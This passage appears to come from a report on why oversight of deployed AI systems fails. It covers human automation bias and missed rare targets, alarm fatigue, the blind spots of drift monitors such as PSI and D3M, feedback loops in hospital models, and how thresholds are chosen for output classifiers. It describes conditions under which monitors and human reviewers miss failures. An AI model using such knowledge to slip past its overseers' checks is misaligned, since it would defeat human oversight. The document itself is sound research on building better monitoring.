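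*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the effects of wrong and missing advice from an automated aid. Participants used the aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process. It worked perfectly for several trials, then gave one group wrong advice and another group none. Both failures made diagnoses slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Missing advice mainly slowed people down, with a modest loss of accuracy.

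A monitor's misses can be more serious than a lack of advice, because someone who has a fault to diagnose has at least been told that there is a fault. When an output classifier misses one of the assistant's bad doses, it raises no alert, just as it raises none for 99,000 harmless conversations. If a dashboard shows a green light when there are no alerts, the miss is arguably closer to wrong advice.

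Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, likens a wider pattern to felling trees, where taller trees fall harder. The more of a job automation takes over, the more it helps when it is right and the more it hurts when it fails, particularly the first time. In one test, people guided a robotic arm past obstacles by hand, by hand with an on-screen line showing the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After training and six trials without a fault, the line led into a table and a separate proximity warning also failed. The autopilot, which had given the best results on normal trials, gave the worst on this one. The line alone had helped in normal use and did little harm when it was wrong.

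In another test, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that was reliable until it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one aircraft too close to another. Performance fell sharply on that first failure, but much less for participants who also had a display of the aircraft's altitudes, which let them see the problem for themselves.

People do not always check less when automation does more. When Manzey and colleagues compared three aids that did progressively more of the work, complacency and automation bias appeared with all three but did not clearly increase from one to the next. In an earlier study they discuss, people checked more when the aid would carry out its own plan unless they vetoed it, though time pressure and practice make that result hard to interpret. Researchers still disagree about whether findings drawn largely from inexperienced volunteers hold for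 qualified operators in realistic simulations.

### Rare targets

In all these experiments, people could fail because they were looking elsewhere, but people also miss rare things when their only task is to search for them.

In the experiment that started this line of research, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Others have since found the same *low-prevalence effect* in searches for road hazards, weapons in baggage and signs of cancer.

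Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect of rarity in a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a special session where half the cases were positive. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session, according to the summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The session also differed from an ordinary working day in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

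People doing such a search might become worse at telling targets from harmless items, or they might require stronger evidence before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in how much evidence people required, but no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from harmless items. It also found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

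Demanding more evidence when targets are rare is sensible up to a point. Let *p* be the share of items that are targets. To keep the expected cost of errors as low as possible, a reviewer should report a target when the evidence is at least

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

times as likely for a target as for a harmless item. If the two errors cost the same, this threshold is 1 when half the items are targets and 99 when 1% are. Take a reviewer who makes 7% errors of each kind at the first threshold, and suppose that the strength of the evidence follows the usual bell curves. Moving to the second threshold would minimise the total number of errors, and the reviewer would then miss about 53% of the targets. So the 30% in Wolfe's experiment need not mean that people were careless. They may have moved less than someone who only counted errors would have.

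A miss and a false alarm are seldom equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold at a prevalence of 1% is the same as it would be at 50% with equally bad errors, so any shift towards answering "nothing there" is a mistake. For failures as rare as the assistant's, a miss would have to be about 10,000 times as bad for the same to hold. It may well be that much worse when a miss means a dangerous dose for a child and a false alarm takes a few minutes of a colleague's time.

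The direction of the effect is well established, but its size is not, including for people who review AI outputs. Caruso and colleagues found a bigger shift when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. Reviewers of AI outputs rarely get such feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate how often they miss targets. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even drift the other way and begin to count borderline cases as targets when real ones become scarce. Smaller studies also reported more extreme shifts, which suggests that the average is too high. The data needed for the analysis were available for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons.

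Most of the experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of items, which is common compared with a problem that occurs in one conversation in 10,000. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, tested much rarer targets, using millions of trials from a game in which players looked for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They seemed to adjust to how often each item appeared. A reviewer who finds rude or biased answers every day may therefore still be poor at spotting answers that give a wrong dose, because those are much rarer.

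Searching pictures of luggage is very different from reviewing conversations about medicine. But if the assistant's reviewers also caught only 27% of failures, 3,000 clean reviews would be consistent with up to about 370 dangerous conversations a day instead of 100.

Studies differ somewhat on why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses in the laboratory are hasty responses. People get used to pressing "no target", press it too soon, and can correct the mistake if the experiment allows it. An undo button would help with hasty responses but not with misses caused by mind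 wandering. Neither account quite fits the explanation that people miss rare targets only because their threshold for reporting a target shifts, and all three causes may operate in different tasks.

### A second checker

Adding a second reviewer can help little, or even make things worse, because each may relax a little when the other is there. Suppose one reviewer working alone misses 30% of failures. Two reviewers who work independently and keep to the same standard would both miss only 9%. If each instead misses 50%, they both miss 25%, which is hardly better than one reviewer's 30% and costs twice as much. If each misses more than about 55% (the square root of 0.3), the pair does worse than one careful reviewer. That threshold is lower if both reviewers find the same failures difficult.

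There is little direct evidence on whether a second person helps find rare targets, and it is discouraging. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect, including having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that pairing did not increase detection and that only one of the seven methods did. That method inserted bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms. (Trials of planted failures build on this idea.) The failure of pairing does not show that each partner tried less, because two people who both demand too much evidence would gain little from working together even if both tried as hard as ever. Parasuraman and Manzey's review reports automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so colleagues cannot be relied on to correct one another.

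The evidence is better when the first checker is a machine, because the flight simulation tested this arrangement. Averaged over the blocks, the constant and the alternating automation each caught 11.5 of every 16 malfunctions and left 4.5 to the human. A person who catches 80% of those brings the total to about 15, while one who catches 30% brings it to about 13. Any difference in the combined result therefore comes from the human, and the 1992 experiment found better combined performance with the alternating system. An organisation that measures its classifier and its reviewers separately and adds the results would miss this effect, because the reviewers' ability depends on the classifier they work behind.

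### Too many alarms

People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a monitor they should heed. *Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond late or not at all to alarms after many have been false. In slides for the National Academies, Wickens describes this "cry wolf" effect and complacency as the two ways trust can fail to match reliability.

False alarms are a common reason people neglect an automated system or switch it off. They often occur because whoever set the alarm threshold did not consider how rare real events would be. Wickens and colleagues note that in research on alerting systems, false alarms have harmed the way people work with the system more than misses have. An organisation might want the opposite, since a miss is usually what hurts the user, but staff experience every false alarm and may never learn of a miss.

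The assistant's classifier raises about 1,009 alerts a day. At five minutes each, they take 84 hours to read, which is a full day's work for 10 or 11 people. A team of five would have to read about twice as fast or skip about half the alerts.

Even a team that opened every alert would be looking for a target present in about 1% of them, and Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets at that rate. If the reviewers did the same, they and the classifier together would stop between six and seven of the 10 dangerous conversations, although the classifier alone catches 9.5. This can happen even with conscientious reviewers who still trust the classifier but have learned, correctly, that most alerts are false alarms.

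Raising the alert threshold might only move the staff from dismissing alerts to relying too much on their absence. When a classifier seldom flags anything and is usually right when it does, people come to rely on it to flag any problem. A reviewer can even make both errors, dismissing the classifier's alerts and never looking at anything it has not flagged.

People sometimes neglect automation for reasons other than false alarms. In experiments by Riley that Gawron describes, students could hand a simple sorting task to an automated system, and only 35% to 50% of them did so. In a later version with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout a period in which it was failing. Asking people how much they trust a system does not establish whether they will rely on it too little or too much. According to Wickens's slides, the correlation between trust as an attitude and reliance as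 a behaviour is often low. A survey in which staff say they remain sceptical of the AI is therefore weak evidence that they check it.

### Is it complacency?

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki criticized how the field drew its conclusions, arguing that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person who checks a reliable system only occasionally may be using their time well, and will still miss some failures. To prove complacency, a researcher must first specify how often the person should have checked, and then show that they checked less often than that.

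The flight simulation is open to this objection. An off-centre pointer stayed visible for only 10 seconds, so to catch every one, participants would have had to check all four gauges at least every 10 seconds, or 60 times in a 10-minute block. At the more reliable constant setting, they would have found two malfunctions in those 60 checks. They also had two other tasks, which the experimenters had told them to focus on.

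But the same experiment gives good reason to doubt that participants were simply using their time rationally. Participants with the alternating system had the same tasks and instructions, caught far more malfunctions, and did not steer or manage fuel any worse. The constant group could apparently have looked more often without doing worse on the other tasks. Rational use of time also cannot easily explain why people whose automation missed seven malfunctions in each block did no better than people whose automation missed two, since the first group had much more to gain from looking. This second point is only suggestive because there were so few participants.

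The space-capsule experiments address the objection more directly because the researchers knew how much checking was enough. A specific set of readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis, and the computer recorded which ones a participant had opened. People who accepted a wrong diagnosis without opening them had checked too little by a standard fixed in advance. One could still argue that opening four readings was not worth the effort when the aid was nearly always right. That depends on how much harm an error would do, and errors in a simulation do no harm.

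Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a different criticism a few years later. They argued that "complacency" is a label for an outcome that gets treated as its explanation. The reasoning is circular, because the operator's complacency is inferred from the missed failure it is supposed to explain. Accident investigators are especially prone to this mistake because they start with the failure and work backwards. Gawron quotes a definition from an American database of aviation incidents that refers to "self-satisfaction" and an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", both of which are hard to observe in a pilot after the event.

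Researchers can avoid a circular explanation by measuring the cause separately from the effect. Answers to a questionnaire filled in beforehand predicted who would monitor poorly, and records of which readings people opened predicted who would follow wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey's account also helps avoid circularity because it replaces a character flaw with a claim about attention, which an experiment can contradict. If people had missed just as many failures when watching the gauges was their only task, that would have been evidence against their account.

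The criticism still matters in practice. An organisation that blames an incident on complacent reviewers will probably tell them to be more careful, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not prevent automation bias. It will find things it can change if it asks what else the reviewers had to do, how many alerts they received and whether they had ever seen the classifier miss something.

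### From the cockpit to the weekly dashboard

Most of these experiments put one person in front of a live task for a few hours. How well their results apply elsewhere depends on the job. A person who reads flagged conversations one after another does nearly what the radiologists and luggage searchers did. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI model is in much the same position as the space capsule participants, but may have no equivalent of the two to four readings that would show whether the diagnosis is right. The job of a safety driver in a self-driving car, like the one in the fatal Uber crash of 2018, is close to the original cockpit case.

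Time pressure matters less for a manager who looks at a dashboard once a week, because the manager has days to respond instead of 10 seconds. Competing tasks matter at least as much, since they fill most of the manager's week. In the flight simulation, the automation missed something at least twice every 10 minutes, whereas a manager may go years without seeing a miss. Experiments that last a few hours cannot measure how years of seeing no problems on a dashboard affect someone's checking. If anything, the effect found in the experiments should be stronger for the manager, but that is an extrapolation.

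The experiments also differ from model monitoring in what the person can see. Participants in the flight simulation could see the drifting pointer, and the air traffic controllers who coped best had a display of the altitudes behind the recommendation, so attention was enough to catch the failure in both cases. A weekly chart of average accuracy does not show the 10 bad doses, so a manager could not find them there, however closely they studied it.

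## Tests of monitors that look for changes in data

An automated drift test makes the same comparison every day, even if it has rarely found anything, so it avoids the lapses of attention seen in human supervisors. The changes it misses depend on which data it compares, how many cases the data include, and how large a difference triggers an alert.

### How a drift monitor works

A drift monitor compares a *reference window*, data from a period when the model worked acceptably, with a *recent window*, such as the past month. It first reduces each case to something it can compare, such as an age band or a list of numbers that summarises an image. If the difference between the windows exceeds a preset threshold, the monitor raises an alert. Later it moves the recent window forward and repeats the comparison.

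In some designs the reference window moves forward too. The monitor then stops sending alerts once the new conditions fill both windows, whether or not the model performs well under them. A slow change may never trigger an alert, because each window looks much like the one before.

### Changes that the inputs cannot reveal

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of drift. *Feature drift* is a change in the distribution of the model's inputs, written P(X). *Prediction drift* is a change in the model's outputs. *Concept drift* is a change in the relation between inputs and right answers, written P(Y | X), the probability of each answer Y given the input X.

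Suppose a health authority lowers the recommended dose of a children's medicine. The next day parents ask the assistant the same questions in the same words, and it gives the same answers, which are now wrong. Only P(Y | X), the distribution of correct answers given the question, has changed.

A better statistical test would not help a monitor detect pure concept drift if the monitor uses only the model's inputs. In pure concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs stays the same. Any statistic computed from the inputs alone then keeps the same distribution too, so the probability of an alert after the change is still the monitor's false alarm rate. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes this argument and reports that none of its monitoring measures changed at all under pure concept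 drift. Since the mathematics guarantees this result, it is more a check of the software than of the theory.

Watching the model's outputs or its confidence doesn't solve the problem, because the model computes both from the input. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on models that rank company shares, proves the related result that if only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, no way of combining a fixed set of predicted-error scores detects the change better than chance. To detect such a change, the assistant's company would need either ground truth or someone who had read the new dosing guideline.

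A model's inputs and the right answers for them often change together. A new disease, for example, changes both what X-rays look like and what a given shadow probably means, so an alert about the inputs can be a useful hint that the model's answers need checking.

### The population stability index

The best-known drift statistic is the *population stability index*, or PSI, which lenders use to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whom a credit score was built. An engineer sorts cases into bins, such as age bands. If *e* is a bin's share of the reference window and *a* its share of the recent window, then

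PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*),

where the sum runs over all the bins. No term is ever negative, so changes in different bins cannot cancel out. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and anything higher a significant change that calls for action.

Suppose that a group for whom the assistant works badly grows from 1% to 2% of its users. With one bin for the group and one for everybody else, the index is

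(0.02 − 0.01) ln(0.02/0.01) + (0.98 − 0.99) ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.007.

The number of badly served people has doubled, but the index is only about a fourteenth of the usual alert level of 0.1. The group would have to grow to more than 6% of users before the index reached that level.

Suppose the share of people who use the assistant on a phone rises from 50% to 70%. The index is 0.17, a "moderate change", although the answers are just as good on a phone. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* notes that the same happens in medicine when the model hardly uses the inputs that shift. The index measures how much of the population has moved between bins, not how well the model serves the people in each bin.

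Even a real alert about an important input can have several explanations. Leest and colleagues describe a shopping site whose model predicts which customers will leave. An alert goes off because visits by younger users have dropped. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger customers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the logs, which someone must repair. The statistic is the same in all three cases, so the engineer has to look at error logs and marketing plans to tell them apart.

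The conventional thresholds also ignore sample size. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, builds on earlier work showing that if nothing has changed, then for large samples

(*nm* / (*n* + *m*)) × PSI

follows a chi-squared distribution with *r* − 1 degrees of freedom, where *n* and *m* are the numbers of cases in the two windows and *r* is the number of bins. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) likewise reports that the proper threshold falls as samples grow and generally rises with the number of groups.

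With ten bins and 200 cases in each window, this formula implies that the index will exceed 0.1 by chance about 35% of the time. With two bins and 100,000 cases in each window, an index of 0.00008 is significant at the 5% level. A calibrated test would therefore easily catch the rare group's growth to 2%, but it would also usually raise an alert if the group grew from 1% to 1.13%. Calibration controls how often chance triggers an alert, but someone still has to decide how large a change is worth investigating.

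Ba also describes two practical problems. If engineers treat the reference shares as exact when they come from a sample no larger than the recent one, a nominal 5% false alarm rate rises to about 31% with five bins. If a category is absent from one window, the logarithm is undefined. Some practitioners set that term to zero or merge the bin with another, which can hide the arrival of an entirely new kind of case. Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays defined when a bin is empty.

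### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift monitors on a large natural change, the arrival of COVID-19. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system and a model that checked X-rays for 14 findings. One monitor compressed each image into 512 numbers, another used the model's 14 outputs, and a third combined the two. To compare two windows of images, each monitor shuffled images between them many times and measured how often chance produced a difference as large as the real one.

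During the first wave, the combined monitor detected the change after a delay and later detected the wave's end. The model's AUC stayed roughly flat throughout. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift, and that hospitals should also monitor the inputs.

Whether the monitor succeeded depends on its purpose. If a hospital wants to know when its patients have changed so that it can retest the model, the alert was correct. If it wants an alert only when the model has got worse, the alert may have been a false alarm.

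The flat AUC does not show which it was. Software extracted the ground truth from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such automatic labelling. AUC also only measures how well a model ranks cases. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model for emergency departments had an AUC of 0.860 on its training data and averaged 0.875 over six later years, but its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The model still ranked patients well, but its probabilities no longer added up to the right number of admissions.

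Kore and colleagues also created artificial drift by adding patients of one kind to the recent window. With 4,000 images in each window, the combined monitor detected a 5% enrichment with patients aged 18 to 35, but detected enrichment with patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. A hospital that relied on this monitor would have less warning of an increase in older patients, and the dashboard would not show that the monitor was less sensitive to it.

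The test's ability to detect a change depended heavily on sample size. When the researchers enriched the recent window with male patients, the test detected the change at 40% enrichment with 4,000 images. With 500 images, the results were never close to statistically significant, even at 50%. The COVID-19 experiment used samples of 500, so the monitor probably detected the pandemic only because the pandemic changed the images so much. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

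Another of these experiments changed the mix of hospital sites. Overall performance scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings moved more. The individual scores made the change easier to see, but they were noisy.

Drift monitoring can also help keep accuracy measurements reliable. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks a fixed monthly sample of 90 men and 10 women, because that was once its mix of patients. If the model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women, the sample's error rate is 9.2%. If the real mix then reverses to 90% women, the true error rate rises to 18.8%, but the sample's error rate stays at 9.2%. A monitor that detected the change in patients would alert staff that their sample was out of date.

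### Looking only for harmful change

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that is meant to raise alerts only for changes that make a model worse, without needing ground truth. It looks for disagreement between slightly different versions of the model. If versions that agree on familiar cases disagree on new ones, the training data probably did not determine the answers to the new cases, and the model may be guessing.

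Engineers first train the model so that its last layer represents a range of plausible settings, from which a program can draw many variants of the model. To measure how much disagreement is normal, the program repeatedly draws a batch of data that resemble the training data, classifies it with the variants, and records the highest rate at which any variant disagrees with the main model. After release, the program computes the same rate for a batch of new inputs and raises an alert if it is higher than, say, 90% of the recorded rates.

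Nguyen and colleagues prove two guarantees for an idealised version of the method, applied to yes-or-no classification. The false alarm rate stays close to the level the engineer chose, even when the inputs shift harmlessly. Given enough data, the method also detects a harmful shift with high probability, provided the greatest possible disagreement is higher on the new data than on the old.

When that condition fails, the method catches harmful shifts at a rate close to its false alarm rate, and no amount of data helps. The condition can fail if the main model was poorly trained, because the variants then already disagree with it often on familiar cases. Disagreement also indicates real error only if the right answers stay the same. After the change in the dosing guideline, all the variants could still agree on the old dose.

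The tests used data on which the models were known to perform worse. The table shows how often three methods raised an alert, with a target false alarm rate of 10%. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the original training data and needs to train more models during monitoring. The output test only checks whether the distribution of the model's outputs has changed.

| Data | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | Output test, 50 inputs |
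|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| Photographs of objects from a new collection | 40% | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 99% | 96% | 87% |

On the photographs, the output test did little better than random alerts at the target rate. Another method caught 98% of the changes in the heart records but only 4% of those in the photographs. An organisation therefore can't assume that a method with good published results will work on its own data. D3M's results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for 50 heart records.

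Nguyen and colleagues also tested a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days. They trained it on data from before 2018, and its performance hardly declined in later years. D3M raised few alerts in that period, while the other, simpler methods raised more. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older ones, performance fell clearly. Every method detected this harmful change, so D3M's advantage on these hospital data was that it raised fewer needless alerts.

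### Two studies in British hospitals

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested the feasibility of a monitoring platform on stored chest X-rays at two National Health Service (NHS) organisations. The platform processed 898 images at one site and 564 at the other, using two commercial AI products. It worked technically, and results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average.

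The input monitor flagged 78 of the 898 images as unusual, and about 90% of these had quality problems, such as poor positioning, so the monitor is useful for quality control. But the researchers set the threshold from the same images, using a method that would flag slightly under 10% of almost any collection, so the number flagged is weak evidence of how many images were poor.

A second monitor used CUSUM charts to check whether either product had begun to report each finding more or less often than expected for patients of that age and sex. Most charts raised no alerts, but one product triggered three and the other triggered one. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of these alerts may be due to chance, because they ran many charts without correcting for the number of charts. They had no ground truth and no known change to detect, so the lack of alerts on most charts could mean that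 the products were stable or that the charts were insensitive.

The platform also tracked how often human readers accepted the AI's results. At the second site, the fitted rate rose from about 70% to just over 80% across ten sessions. The study's abstract says this suggests growing automation bias, but the results section says more cautiously that the readers may have been learning to trust a good product appropriately. The two explanations call for opposite responses, and only ground truth could show which is right.

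A simpler statistic, the recall rate, showed a serious problem in a study of breast screening. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammography system at 12 London sites without letting it influence care (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). They had used data about eight years old to set the score at which the system recommends recalling a woman for further tests. After two weeks, the system was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

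Kelly and colleagues attribute part of the drift to newer X-ray machines, and write that the change of machine type doubled the recall rate. But when they compared two machines from one manufacturer in older data, they found a smaller increase of about 70%, from 6.3% on the older model to 10.9% on the newer one. They also mention changes in the patients and in how human readers behaved.

The system's AUC was 0.98 in both the earlier data and live use, so a team that watched only AUC would have seen nothing wrong. The system still ranked mammograms well, but the cut-off no longer suited the scores. Nearly one woman in eight at the second service would have been recommended further tests.

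The recall rate worked well as a warning because staff had it immediately, knew roughly what it should be, and could compare it with the rate of human readers assessing the same women. It could not show which of the additional recalls were cancers. After the researchers raised the cut-off, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The researchers wanted them to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's rate, which was now 4.7% at both services, so the second service still missed the target. Two months of data were too little to check whether the system worked equally well for different groups of women.

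### When acting on a warning makes it look wrong

The mammography system ran silently, so its recommendations could not change what happened to the women. Once clinicians act on a model's predictions, even perfectly recorded outcomes can make the model seem more or less accurate than it is.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the correct warning is recorded as a false alarm.

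Suppose such a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients would deteriorate, and so would 10 of the others. The model's precision is 40%, and its sensitivity is 40 out of 50, or 80%. If treatment saves 30 of the 40, only 10 flagged patients deteriorate, along with the 10 unflagged ones. Measured precision falls to 10% and measured sensitivity to 50%, although the model has not changed.

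Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found this kind of effect in simulations. When a model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and measured precision by about 65%. A hospital could abandon a model that appeared to be getting worse only because the treatments it prompted were saving patients. A hospital that knows about the effect could instead dismiss a real decline as a sign of success.

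The reverse effect, in which a model scores well while harming patients, is a more direct source of misplaced confidence. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest, who tend to have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping, and they die sooner, as the model predicted. The survival gap between the two groups widens, so the AUC stays high or even rises.

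Retraining can make this worse. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a certain kind of patient, and a rule denies life support to anyone below 10%. Those patients then die, and retraining the model on the new records lowers their predicted chance to zero.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two kinds of patient, that a rise in AUC after release can mean either benefit or harm, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. They also show that if predicted risks match observed risks both before and after release, the model has not changed outcomes and so has been useless for treatment decisions.

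The cleanest remedy is to withhold the model's predictions from some patients at random and measure accuracy on them. This is hard to justify once doctors regard the model as part of good care. Hospitals can also randomise whole wards, but such trials are slow and expensive. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) adapted a CUSUM chart to the problem, and the chart raised an alarm during the pandemic for a model that predicts nausea after surgery. Ansari and colleagues point out that in simulations the method becomes less effective as doctors trust the model more, which is when the distortion is greatest.

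The paper proposes estimating how many bad outcomes the additional treatment prevented and adding them back. In simulations, this produced an estimate close to the true accuracy. The method requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works and an untestable assumption that no unrecorded factor influenced both who received treatment and how they fared. It also applies only to models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient and affect care only through alerts.

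Historical data may carry the same distortion. Scotland has a tool that predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that family doctors could already see the tool's scores, and might have acted on them, when researchers developed the next version. A reference window from that period would describe patients whose care an earlier model may have influenced.

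### When silence is informative

The absence of an alert from a drift monitor is evidence against a problem only if that problem would probably have triggered one. Suppose the assistant's company compares 100,000 conversations from each of two days. If a software fault cut every message off after 50 words, a monitor that tracks message length would almost certainly raise an alert, so the absence of one is good evidence that no such fault has occurred. The same is true of a large change in the languages people use, if the monitor tracks language.

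The strength of that evidence depends on the sample size. A calibrated test on 100,000 conversations a day would almost certainly detect a group growing from 1% to 2% of users. With 500 conversations in each window, it would miss that growth about three times in four, so the lack of an alert would barely change the odds that the group had grown. The company can find out which changes its monitor would miss by adding artificial drift to stored data, as Kore and colleagues did, and running the monitor at the sample size it actually uses.

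In the case of the changed dosing guideline, the lack of an alert is no evidence that the model is still working, whatever the sample size, because parents ask the same questions as before. The lack of an alert is also weak evidence when the reference window has moved past the change, or when the monitor tracks only broad categories and the failure affects a few people within one of them.

Staff also need to know whether the monitor ran at all, because a dashboard that shows only alerts looks the same when data are missing as when there is no drift. At the second FAMOS site, the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them, so they could not report on the inputs or the AI's outputs there.

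## Tests of classifiers that check a model's outputs

An output classifier checks the content of each answer, so it can flag a wrong dose even when no drift statistic changes. At five minutes each, the assistant's 100,000 daily conversations would take people about 8,300 hours to read, a full day's work for more than 1,000 reviewers. A classifier can check them all for a small fraction of what those reviewers would cost, and it applies the same rule to every conversation. People place too much confidence in a classifier when they assume that its error rates on a test set also hold in ordinary use.

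### Choosing a threshold

Developers start with a written definition of a harm and a set of answers labelled harmful or harmless. A program learns from these examples to score new answers, usually between 0 and 1. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built such classifiers at Microsoft for eight behaviours that may contribute to psychological harm, such as a chatbot claiming to have emotions or suggesting that it can replace human relationships. They used language models to provoke these behaviours and to label 47,062 answers, and a person then labelled a smaller set. The researchers used 70% of the smaller set to choose thresholds and kept the rest for the final test, because a threshold nearly always looks better on the data used to choose it.

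Suppose an expert has labelled ten of the assistant's answers. The four dangerous ones score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.45, and the six harmless ones score 0.80, 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. No threshold separates the two groups, so the company has to choose which mistakes to accept.

| Threshold | Dangerous answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 (scores 0.70 and 0.45) | 0 | 80% |
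| 0.65 | 1 (score 0.45) | 1 (score 0.80) | 80% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 2 (scores 0.80 and 0.60) | 80% |

Accuracy is the same in every row because it counts a miss and a false alarm as one mistake each. A company that reported only "80% accurate" could be missing half the dangerous answers or none of them. Many papers instead report the *F1 score*, which is 2*PS*/(*P* + *S*), where *P* is precision and *S* is sensitivity. It doesn't count harmless answers that the classifier leaves alone, so a classifier can't score well just because dangerous answers are rare. But like accuracy, it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

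The best threshold depends on what happens after an alert. If the company blocks flagged answers, each false alarm deprives a parent of useful advice, but if it only logs them, a false alarm does little harm. The company may therefore log answers above a low threshold and block only those above a high one. With the thresholds in the table, it could truthfully announce that its classifier detects every dangerous answer, even though it blocks only half of them.

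Google DeepMind had to choose a threshold for classifiers that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on the false alarm rate for ordinary traffic and 5 on the miss rate. Despite the larger weight on false alarms, this rule can accept many of them to avoid one miss, because the weights apply to rates and harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. If 10 requests in 100,000 were harmful, the rule would treat one more miss as equally bad as about 1,000 more false alarms, since the miss would raise the miss rate by 10 percentage points and the false alarms would raise the false alarm rate by one point.

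Test sets often contain few harmful examples, which makes the measured sensitivity uncertain. A classifier that catches 38 of 40 harmful examples has a measured sensitivity of 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 99%. At the assistant's rate of 10 failures a day, that range corresponds to missing anywhere from one failure every 10 days to nearly two a day.

### From the test set to ordinary use

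Akpinar and colleagues' simplest classifiers had an average precision of 76% and a sensitivity of 74% on the answers kept for the final test. The researchers then ran the classifiers on real conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, and estimated a precision of 38% from a sample of 100 flagged cases, with a wide margin of error. Precision was 66% on another set of real conversations, from people whose chats showed signs of delusion.

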